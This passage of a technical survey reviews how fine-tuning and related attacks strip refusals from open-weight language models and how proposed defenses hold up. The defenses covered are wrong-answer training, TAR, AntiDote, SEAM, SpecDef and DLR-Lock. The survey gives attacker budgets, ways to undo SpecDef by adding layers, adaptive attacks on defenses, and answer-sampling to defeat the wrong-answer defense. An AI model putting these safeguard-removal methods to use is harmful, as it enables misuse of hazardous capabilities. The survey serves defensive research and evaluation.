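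Russinovich simulates the removal of refusal during training and teaches the model wrong answers only in that state, so that the attack triggers them. Separate training goals preserve the unedited model's behavior. A harmless experiment on Qwen3-14B used a marker string in place of the wrong answers. A model trained this way produced the marker in 0.55% of its answers before a real attack and 99.98% after. With ordinary training, the rates were 78.31% before and 0.14% after.

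The main test covered eight models from five families. Russinovich ran a new attack on each defended model and accepted it only if it removed refusals and exposed genuinely harmful content, so a failed attack couldn't count as a success for the defense. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each answer had a "fatal flaw", meaning the procedure would fail as written. None of the test requests had appeared in training.

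| Model | Answers with a fatal flaw, attacked without the defense | Attacked with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10% | 51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% |
| gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6% | 62% |

Seven models met the targets that Russinovich had set in advance, which included a fatal-flaw rate of at least 40%, but Qwen3.5-9B didn't. An ordinary attack success rate wouldn't show the effect, because a classifier that checks only for compliance counts almost all of these wrong answers as successes.

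The true gains are probably smaller than the table shows. A human expert who didn't know GPT-4.1's verdicts confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws it had reported, but also found flaws in many answers it had passed. Adjusting for the expert's judgments cut the estimated gains roughly in half.

An attacker can also ask the same question many times and look for agreement between the answers. With 64 answers per request, this produced a fully usable procedure for 8% of the test requests on Qwen3-14B, 25% on gemma-4-31B and 63% on Qwen3.5-27B. These rates come from only 24 requests per model, but 63% is clearly a failure of the defense. The method works when the correct details recur and the errors vary, and does badly when the model repeats the same error.

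Russinovich also tried to repair the attacked Qwen3-14B by training it further. Training on harmless data reduced the fatal-flaw rate from 83% to 42%, but the share of critical details that were correct stayed at about 16%, because the model's answers became vaguer. Training on unchecked harmful answers from a different model reduced the fatal-flaw rate to 30% and raised the share of correct details to 38%, still below the 53% for an attacked model that never had the defense. An attacker with a good outside source of information can therefore undo much of the protection.

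The defense does nothing against an attacker who gets around refusals with a prompt, without changing the weights. When Russinovich did this to the defended Qwen3-14B, 19% of the answers had fatal flaws, about the same as without the defense. Supplying the opening of an answer would presumably work too, since it also leaves the weights unchanged. The defense also works only if no undefended copy of the model is public, so it can't protect models already released.

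A wrong procedure can also be dangerous. In an audit of the attacked models' answers, 6.9% of those from defended models had errors that could make the procedure more dangerous, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. People who download an altered copy without knowing about the defense could also get false answers that sound confident, so Russinovich says developers would have to disclose the defense.

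## An attacker who can compute gradients

Developers teach a model to refuse by computing gradients on examples of refusals and adjusting the weights to make refusals more likely. A level 4 attacker can use the same method with examples of compliance. This is more powerful than anything at level 3, where the attacker has to find a refusal direction and decide how to remove it. A gradient shows which way to move every weight, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the model's refusals work.

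### How training changes a refusal

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Let x be a request and let y be an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights θ to minimize the loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here π_θ is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the request and the tokens before it. The loss is low if the model is likely to write y. The formula is the same whether y is a refusal or a harmful answer.

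Suppose a model gives the opening word "Sure" a probability of 0.001 after a harmful request, but once an answer starts this way, the model gives each later token of the harmful answer a probability of 0.5. With natural logarithms, "Sure" adds 6.9 to the loss and each later token adds 0.7. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score (the number the model turns into a probability) is the probability minus 1. This is −0.999 for "Sure" and −0.5 for each later token, so training pushes up the score of "Sure" most strongly.

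The probability of the whole answer is a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂, y₃, … | x, y₁)

Safety fine-tuning can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. The attacker then has to raise only that factor, because the rest of the harmful answer is still as likely as in the base model.

### The first few tokens

Real safety fine-tuning seems to work roughly like this. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Llama began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When they started the answers of the base models, which had no safety fine-tuning, with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A model can therefore look safe on such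 a test after learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

They also compared the chat and base models' predictions, token by token, on harmful answers and found much larger differences for the first few tokens than for later ones. One likely reason is that people who write training examples don't start a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. A model that always opens with a refusal during training also gets almost no feedback on what it would have written after a different opening.

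When the Llama chat model was trained on 100 harmful examples, the loss and gradients were largest for the first few tokens, and the model's predictions for those tokens changed most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Another experiment tested whether the early tokens mattered by using a training loss that discouraged large changes in the model's predictions for the first five tokens and constrained later ones much less. With this loss, training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama's attack success rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary training. Someone who trains their own copy has no reason to use the modified loss, so it can protect a model only when the developer controls the training.

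Training can make refusals less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a different order for the training examples that made the model suppress unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. This also helped against prefilling. But a model that resists prefilling can still be vulnerable to further training. When Qi, Panda and colleagues taught Llama 2 to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning, the success rate of a five-token prefill fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. Harmful fine-tuning still broke the model, though in several cases less completely.

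### How small a budget is enough

Anyone with the weights can compute gradients, so it makes sense to divide level 4 by how many examples the attacker has, how many steps they train for and how much computing power they can pay for.

Very little fine-tuning was already enough to remove refusals in 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 10 harmful examples for five steps. The share of test instructions that got an answer GPT-4 judged maximally harmful rose from 0.3% to 50%. It was 80.3% with 50 examples and 80.0% with 100.

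None of the test instructions had appeared in training, so the model had become more willing to comply in general. Its standard refusal openings probably help explain this. If a model begins nearly every refusal with the same few words, training it not to use them on ten requests is likely to affect its responses to many others.

Fine-tuning larger models to remove their safety training didn't cost much more. Lermen and Rogers-Smith (2024, first released in 2023) used one GPU and less than $200 to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model in *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70b*. The fine-tuned model refused only about 1% of requests on two refusal benchmarks and kept its general abilities on two other benchmarks.

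Fine-tuning attacks have continued to need few harmful examples as models have changed. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that 10 harmful examples can almost entirely remove a model's safeguards. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues trained adapters for six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5 to 100 harmful examples. The original models refused 91% to 100% of harmful test requests. After training on 100 examples, no model refused more than 6%, and a safety classifier rated 84% to 98% of the answers unsafe. The smallest number of examples that worked varied by model.

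A missing refusal doesn't always mean a harmful answer. Across 91,090 answers to harmful requests, Lee and colleagues found 9,653 on which their refusal detector and the safety classifier disagreed. In 92% of those, the detector found no refusal but the classifier rated the answer safe. Counting only lost refusals therefore makes an attack look somewhat more successful.

### TamperBench

Budgets from different papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own models, attacks and tests. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and included base and instruction-tuned models, as well as five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defenses.

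Two of the attacks train on harmless data, one adjusting all the weights and the other using LoRA. Two more do the same with harmful data, and another trains on harmful data in several languages. Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply when a request is written in the style of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. The ninth alters the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing the weights.

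They tried 40 training configurations for each model and attack. They scored answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, which gives a score from 0 to 1 based on whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. They then chose the configuration with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered the model's result on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10% of its original value.

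The limit on lost ability makes a big difference. Without it, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

Even with the limit, at least one attack pushed every model above 0.74. These are the average scores of the six attacks that train on harmful data:

| Attack | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Harmful data, all weights | 0.82 |
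| Harmful data, LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Harmful data in several languages | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, but its lead over plain fine-tuning is small, so an attacker who knows nothing about jailbreak-tuning loses very little. Altering the internal representations was much less effective on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

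Choosing the best of 40 runs and reporting its score on the same test probably inflates the score slightly. The score is still a reasonable estimate for this attacker, who can also train many versions and keep the best one.

Some differences between models have little to do with safety. The smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 after the malicious attacks and the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the small model's answers were less specific and less convincing. Mistral 7B Instruct reached 0.90, among the highest scores, but it had already scored 0.64 before any attack.

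Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test that used LoRA to fine-tune on 64 harmful examples. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, while the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families reached 0.81 and 0.83.

Of the five defended versions of Llama 3 8B, only the one trained with TAR kept noticeably more of its refusals than the undefended model. It refused 38% of harmful requests on average after the malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model, and its worst-case score was 0.12 lower. But before any attack it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap arose because the TAR model ignored the required answer format, and a more forgiving grader raised its score to 24%.

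TAR's apparent strength also depends on which model grades the answers. With a smaller grading model, its average score after the malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. That gap is much larger than the one in the main grader's worst-case scores.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a small budget. When the attacker was limited to 64 steps and data that was 2% harmful, tuning the settings of a defense called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of the two defenses in this comparison let the score reach at least 0.82. A report that a defense resists fine-tuning is therefore of little use unless it states the attacker's budget.

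### Harmless data can also remove refusals

People can weaken a model's refusals by accident when they train it further. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of maximally harmful answers on their test rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. The effect depends on the model and the data. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that training on summaries of conversations raised the attack success rate against Llama 2 from 1.5% to 23.4% but barely changed the rate against Gemma. Training on mathematics problems raised the rate against Llama 2 to only 3.3%.

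Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found much larger effects after five passes over only 100 Alpaca examples. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B as released and after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
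|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

The extra safety training made the models look perfect before fine-tuning but gave little protection afterwards. Fine-tuning with LoRA did far less damage than training all the weights, especially with 100 examples.

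Full training on 100 examples lowered Qwen's score on the knowledge test MMLU by 3 to 5 points, which fits Guo and colleagues' description of the loss of general ability as mild. The same training lowered Llama's score by 14 to 16 points, and after 5,000 examples it was about 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A loss that large would spoil the model for most purposes, so a careful user would probably notice it and train more gently.

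They also tested whether a few unusual examples cause the damage. Using two published methods, they picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. The attack success rate on Llama still rose to between 53% and 71%.

The refusals were easy to restore, and ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples. After training on 5,000, 50 were enough. Starting the answer with a refusal also helped, without any training. This lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama model with the most safety training, but the rate was still 34.9% for the version with 256 safety examples. Scores on the general tests barely changed in most cases, but those tests may not show whether the repaired models also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

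Adding a few safety examples at the end of fine-tuning is useful for someone acting in good faith, but it doesn't protect against an attacker, who won't add them.

The quick recovery suggests that fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognize harmful requests. Lee and colleagues tested this more directly by training a simple classifier on the original models' activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. When they applied it unchanged to models that had stopped refusing after training on 100 harmful examples, it still had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.995. However, activations from three base models without safety fine-tuning separated the same prompts almost as well as activations from their safety-trained versions. The ability to tell the prompts apart therefore seems to come mostly from pre-training, and finding it in the attacked models doesn't show that their safety fine-tuning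 survived.

It is less clear where in the network fine-tuning disrupts refusal. Guo and colleagues point to the last layer, because copying its activation from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the model's preference for refusing. But the last layer's activation almost completely determines the next token, so copying it should restore the preference wherever the damage is. Lee and colleagues copied one layer's activations at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B after harmful training, copying a layer about halfway through the network restored at least half of the refusals that copying the last layer restored. The later layers could evidently still produce a refusal given the right input.

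### Fine-tuning services

Some companies let customers fine-tune models without seeing the weights. The customer supplies the data, the company computes the gradients, and the customer can then use the fine-tuned model. This customer holds less than a level 4 attacker but can achieve some of the same things. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues submitted 10 harmful examples to OpenAI's service in 2023, the share of maximally harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports similar weaknesses in the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune at the time. The company can inspect the data, test the fine-tuned model, withdraw it or add its own training examples. Mixing 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of maximally harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%. *A Multi-Tiered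 AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes removing safeguards as far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. Irreversibility is the clearer difference, because fine-tuning through a company's service can already cost less than $0.20.

### Restoring or adding knowledge

Removing refusals only gives the attacker access to knowledge already in the weights. Training the model on a subject that the developer filtered out of its training data usually takes far more steps than removing refusals.

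An attacker who restores knowledge may also damage the model along the way, so a test at the end of training can miss a lot. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measure the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each check, they multiply the model's error rate on questions about hazardous biology by its average accuracy on general questions:

TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

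The overall score comes from the area under this curve. Suppose a model starts with a biology error rate of 0.7 and a general accuracy of 0.6, and its error rate suddenly drops to 0.3 when the safeguard fails. The average over the run is 0.37 if the drop happens at step 400 and 0.20 if it happens at step 50, although the model ends in the same state either way.

Among 11 models, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini scored highest, at 0.358. A Llama 3 8B model defended with TAR scored lowest, at 0.145, because it did badly on the general questions. But most of the models were ordinary releases, so a high score may mean only that a model never knew much about hazardous biology. Each test had only 100 questions, which makes small differences in rank unreliable.

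Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI studied an attacker with a far larger budget. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could collect specialist data and spend perhaps millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy. First, they rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its abilities on general tests.

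They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology by training it to answer specialist questions and search the web. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 model on one of the company's internal tests and lower on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web access.

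Training for cyberattacks achieved much less. The team trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, but its small improvement on harder puzzles was within the margin of error. Without hints, it solved none of the exercises in simulated computer networks. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Most failures came from general problems such as giving up too early or managing time badly.

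OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the company's "High" level of risk in either field. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The study supports the view that adding ability is harder than removing refusals, but it doesn't establish how much adding ability costs. The budget of millions was an assumption about the attacker, and gpt-oss had already gone through extensive training of the same kind, which left less room for improvement. In a different setting, David and Gervais got a large gain on legitimate security tasks by training only an adapter on small Qwen models.

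Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could do. Their datasets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI had also roughly halved several kinds of biology data, but this seemed to make little difference, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model without the reduction.

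OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because, on most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near its level. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one release standing out.

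## Defenses against fine-tuning, and attackers who know them

A few steps of further training can undo ordinary safety fine-tuning, so researchers have tried to build models that resist such training. These defenses also have to leave the model useful, since overwriting the weights with random numbers would stop all misuse but would also make the model useless.

### Rehearsing the attack

One approach is to attack the model during its own training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR that does this. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning, and repeats four steps:

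1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would. Call the result attack(θ).
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy is.
3. Adjust the original θ so that the same attack would do less damage.
4. Adjust θ to keep its performance on harmless text.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights that minimize

λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

L_TR measures the damage after an attack, E averages it over a set of simulated attacks, and L_retain measures lost usefulness. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between limiting damage and keeping the model useful. Calculating exactly how θ affects the result of many training steps would take a lot of compute, so TAR approximates this by computing the gradient at the attacked copy and applying it to θ, as if the attack had added a fixed amount to each weight.

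The choice of L_TR matters a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximize the simulated attacker's loss, it rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack but was low again later. For hazardous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over the possible next tokens, as a model with no knowledge would. This eventually held back the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

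Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker with a limited budget, such as 500 fine-tuning steps. They tested their safeguard, TAR, against up to 26 attacks, including some they added after those attacks broke earlier versions. On average, TAR was far more resistant than 12 earlier safeguards when the protected models had similar general ability.

Later tests were less favorable. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained a TAR model with the aim of reaching 60% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. With the smallest of five step sizes, the model scored 31% after 510 steps. With the other four, it passed 60% after an average of 66 to 126 steps, while an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B needed 10 to 30. TAR therefore multiplied the number of steps needed by roughly three to seven, but this was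 far from the resistance to hundreds of steps that its designers reported.

TAR also costs a lot of usefulness. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, it lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU score by about 20 points.

Simulating a full attack for every update is slow, so AntiDote uses a second, smaller network instead. This network takes the model's activations on a harmful request as input and produces a malicious adapter for the model. The two train in turns with the adapter attached. The second network is trained to reduce the log-probability of a safe answer minus that of a harmful one, and the model is trained to increase this difference. The model also trains on ordinary tasks with the adapter removed, so that learning to resist attacks interferes less with learning to be useful.

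Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on data that was 20% harmful. The models protected by AntiDote then gave unsafe answers to 5.1% to 9.8% of test requests, compared with 24.1% to 33.0% for models protected by TAR and 31.5% to 44.2% for models without a special defense. The researchers report that AntiDote lowered scores on tests of general ability by less than 0.5%.

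Booster did almost as well as AntiDote on the same test, with 8.1% to 13.5% of answers unsafe, but it failed against TamperBench's full-strength attack. AntiDote's low scores are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who trains only on harmful examples, even though Sanyal and colleagues say they designed it for an attacker with no fixed method or budget.

### Making harmful training damage the model

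SEAM lets the attacker teach the model to comply, but is designed to make the model useless in the process. *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAM as shaping the weights so that the gradients for harmful answers and ordinary tasks point in opposite directions.

Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. An attacker who takes a small step of size η to reduce the harmful loss changes the ordinary loss by about

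−η (g_h · g_b)

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so the ordinary loss goes up. The attacker gets a model that complies with harmful requests but is worse at everything, including answering those requests.

Two related defenses aim to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model in other ways. CTRAP simulates a harmful training step and teaches the resulting model to answer ordinary requests with a fixed error token. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, so that removing this behavior also damages the model's ability to follow instructions.

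SEAM reduces usefulness less than TAR does, lowering MMLU scores by about 5 points in Kuo and colleagues' tests. But the gradients oppose each other at the released weights, and that opposition may weaken as training changes the weights. Removing the refusal direction doesn't involve following a gradient, which probably helps explain why that attack worked so well against SEAM.

### Slowing training down

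Other defenses try to make all further training slow. How fast training can go depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose a model has just two weights, a and b, and the loss is

½(La² + b²)

where L is the curvature in the direction of a. A training step of size η multiplies a by (1 − ηL) and b by (1 − η). If L = 1, one step of size 1 takes both weights to zero, the best possible value. If L is a million, any step larger than 0.000002 makes a grow instead of shrink. At that step size, b takes about 350,000 steps to get halfway to zero.

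Spectral deformation, or SpecDef, uses this effect. Rosati and colleagues take the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, multiply its top singular values by a large number α, and insert a new layer that undoes the scaling. The model gives the same answers as before, but the curvature of its loss is now enormous. The procedure requires no training, and changing ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds.

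In one test, SpecDef was applied to five layers of a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already been through unlearning. The model counted as ruined when its perplexity doubled. With α = 10,000, every attempt to retrain it on hazardous biology ruined it, within about 13 steps on average, at all five step sizes. Without SpecDef, the same model relearned the subject in 20 to 120 steps. Harmful fine-tuning to remove refusals was harder to stop. With α = 10,000, at least one of three runs left the model usable by the same perplexity measure at four of the five step sizes. Every run ruined the model only when α was 1,000,000.

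Scores on general tests changed by at most about one point, even when α was a billion. But SpecDef also blocks people who want to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes.

SpecDef offers almost no protection against someone who recognizes it. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can restore the original matrix by combining the layer SpecDef inserts with its neighbor. They recommend this kind of defense for preventing accidents, such as a customer removing refusals by mistake, not for stopping a determined attacker.

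### The limits of slowing training

A better version might hide the inserted layers. In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues published two theorems about what any such version could achieve.

The first theorem concerns changes that leave a model's answers the same but raise the curvature without limit. It assumes that the inputs have limited size and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices, such as activation functions, don't greatly amplify what passes through them. It assumes the same of those parts' first two derivatives. Under these assumptions, any such change must alter the weight matrices.

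The second theorem puts an upper limit on how many layers an attacker needs to add to undo this defense. Let M be the largest singular value in any of a model's n weight matrices. An attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k), without changing the model's answers, by adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers. For example, if M is a million and k = 3, the largest singular value drops to 100, and the attacker needs at most two extra layers for each existing one. If the developer increases M to a trillion, the attacker can still reduce it to 100 with k = 6, which takes at most five extra layers for each existing one and makes the attacker's model about twice as large as it was with k = 3.

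Rosati and colleagues checked this on a Llama 3.1 8B model with one altered layer. Adding one layer undid an α of 100,000, adding two undid a million, and adding three undid a billion. The model then relearned hazardous biology in 30 to 130 steps, compared with 80 for the same model without SpecDef.

Undoing the defense took more computing resources when it had altered every layer. For the small model SmolLM2-360M, the attacker needed about four times as many parameters at α = 100,000 and ten times as many at α = 10,000,000. At the higher value, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. For a large model, a tenfold increase in parameters could put the attack out of reach of someone with a single graphics card. It wouldn't stop a company or a government, and either could publish the model with the defense undone.

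These figures are upper limits on the resources an attacker would need. Combining layers requires much less when the defense is as visible as plain SpecDef.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that no method can provide security just by slowing convergence. The theorems support most of this, but they don't rule out training that is slow because it gets stuck in a bad region or because good weights are far from the starting point. Rosati and colleagues set these possibilities aside because earlier research suggests that bad regions are rare and hard to find, and that pre-trained weights are already close to good ones, which is a reasonable argument but not a proof. The theorems also don't cover defenses that make each training step require more compute, or models that never learned the hazardous material.

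### A lock with a price

DLR-Lock, from Apple, makes each step more expensive. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, begin with a definition of what it means to lock a model. Let f be the original model and g the released one. For a task T and a level of performance p, let C(f → p) be the cheapest way to get f to that level, in hours of GPU time. The minimum covers every method an attacker could actually carry out, and includes the cost of failed trial runs. The release is locked with factor κ > 1 if

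C(g → p) ≥ κ · C(f → p)

for every task and every p. The locked model must also be nearly as good as the original on every task before anyone fine-tunes it.

Sakamoto and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle in assuming that the attacker knows the method. But they also assume that the attacker's budget is far below the cost of pre-training an equivalent model or distilling the locked one, which means training a new model to imitate its outputs. No lock can prevent either, since pre-training doesn't use the locked model and distillation uses only its outputs.

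This puts a ceiling on κ. An attacker can always build an unlocked equivalent, at a cost of C_build, and then fine-tune that. So C(g → p) can't exceed C_build + C(f → p), which means that

κ ≤ 1 + C_build / C(f → p)

If the equivalent costs $500,000 to build and $50 to fine-tune, κ can be at most 10,001. Even at that maximum, the attacker pays the $500,000 only once. If they publish the unlocked model, everyone else pays only $50 to fine-tune it.

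DLR-Lock exploits the fact that training must keep each layer's results in memory, while a program that only runs the model can discard them. It replaces each of the model's MLP blocks, which process one token at a time, with a chain of about 145 very thin layers with roughly the same total number of weights. The developer trains each chain to copy the block it replaces, then trains all the chains together to match the original model's predictions.

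The memory needed for ordinary training grows roughly in proportion to d/r, where d is the number of values the model stores for each token and r is the width of the thin layers. With d = 4096 and r = 128, that ratio is 32. An attacker can store less by recomputing results when needed, but this adds about a third to the arithmetic.

Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned locked and unlocked versions of Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia text. The locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its best result as the unlocked model needed to match it, and it never reached the unlocked model's best result. Counting the recomputation, the locked model needed at least 4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4 times as much arithmetic. It took 109 times as long to run, but they say this overstates the slowdown because the locked model ran without the software that speeds it up.

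The lock made the model somewhat worse. Its MMLU score fell from 40.3 to 36.8 and its score on easy science questions fell from 55.9 to 50.7, but its score on yes-or-no questions did not change. At the strongest setting, an 8-billion-parameter model took 1.22 times as long to read sequences of 32,768 tokens and 2.35 times as long to read sequences of 1,024.

The attack still took a lot of compute with the new layers frozen or with LoRA. Converting the chains back into ordinary blocks took about as much compute as locking the model. This makes the practical ceiling on κ lower than pre-training compute would suggest, because a developer would normally use less compute to lock a model than to pre-train it.

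A factor of 6.4 is also small when fine-tuning is so cheap. It would raise Lermen and Rogers-Smith's cost from less than $200 to less than $1,280. Like SpecDef, DLR-Lock raises the cost of harmless fine-tuning too. Since it only makes training harder, it presumably wouldn't stop an attacker who removes the refusal direction without training.

DLR-Lock avoids a problem with searching for weights that resist training. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that the developer must use gradients to find weights on which gradients work badly. They tried such a search on a tiny network that recognizes handwritten digits, with 29 penalty strengths and three step sizes. No run made the network much harder to train while preserving its behavior, although they knew such weights existed.

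### Fifteen defenses, one weakness

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 defenses against harmful fine-tuning and found that they use only two strategies. Twelve of them, including TAR and AntiDote, are meant to keep the model as it is, so that harmful training makes no progress. The other three, SEAM, CTRAP and SDD, let harmful training succeed but are meant to ruin the model in the process.

They also sorted the defenses by what the developer's training optimizes, in addition to the usual goals of safety and usefulness:

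| Template | What the extra training does | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Keeps the model safe after any small change to its weights or activations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, part of Antibody |
| Information removal | Scrambles the model's activations on harmful requests | RepNoise, part of KT-IPA |
| Look-ahead | Simulates an attack and penalizes a bad outcome | TAR, AntiDote, Booster, MLAC, CTRAP, parts of Antibody and KT-IPA |
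| Coupling trap | Ties progress on harmful answers to a loss of general ability | SEAM, SDD |

All four templates leave the harmful behavior within reach. The developer makes it hard to reach from the released weights, or along the path an expected attack would take, but doesn't show that every other path is blocked. Zloczower and colleagues suspect this can't be fixed as long as the model still has the ability. In their view, an attacker who adapts to such a defense can always find a nearby model that is both harmful and useful.

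They designed an attack around this weakness and ran it on six of the defenses. The table shows how many percentage points the attack added to the defended models' rates of harmful answers.

| Defense | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 20.0 | 30.7 | 41.6 |
| CTRAP | 22.9 | 32.4 | 37.5 |
| VAA | 70.7 | 23.9 | 70.5 |
| Vaccine | 70.1 | 50.0 | 70.7 |
| SDD | 70.5 | 69.1 | 69.3 |

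The sixth defense, a form of SAM-unlearning, was available only as a single finished model, and its rate rose by 73.8 points. For the five defenses in the table, average scores on four tests of general ability changed by −1.8 to +6.5 points, so the attacked models remained about as capable as before. A second type of attack raised SDD's rate by 64 to 71 points but reduced general ability more, by up to 7.6 points.

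The results are stronger for some defenses than for others. For VAA on Qwen3-8B, the variation between three runs was larger than the average increase, so the attack may have failed in some of them. Booster and CTRAP held up better than the other defenses. The increases include whatever an ordinary fine-tuning attack would have achieved, so they don't show how much the attacker gained by adapting.

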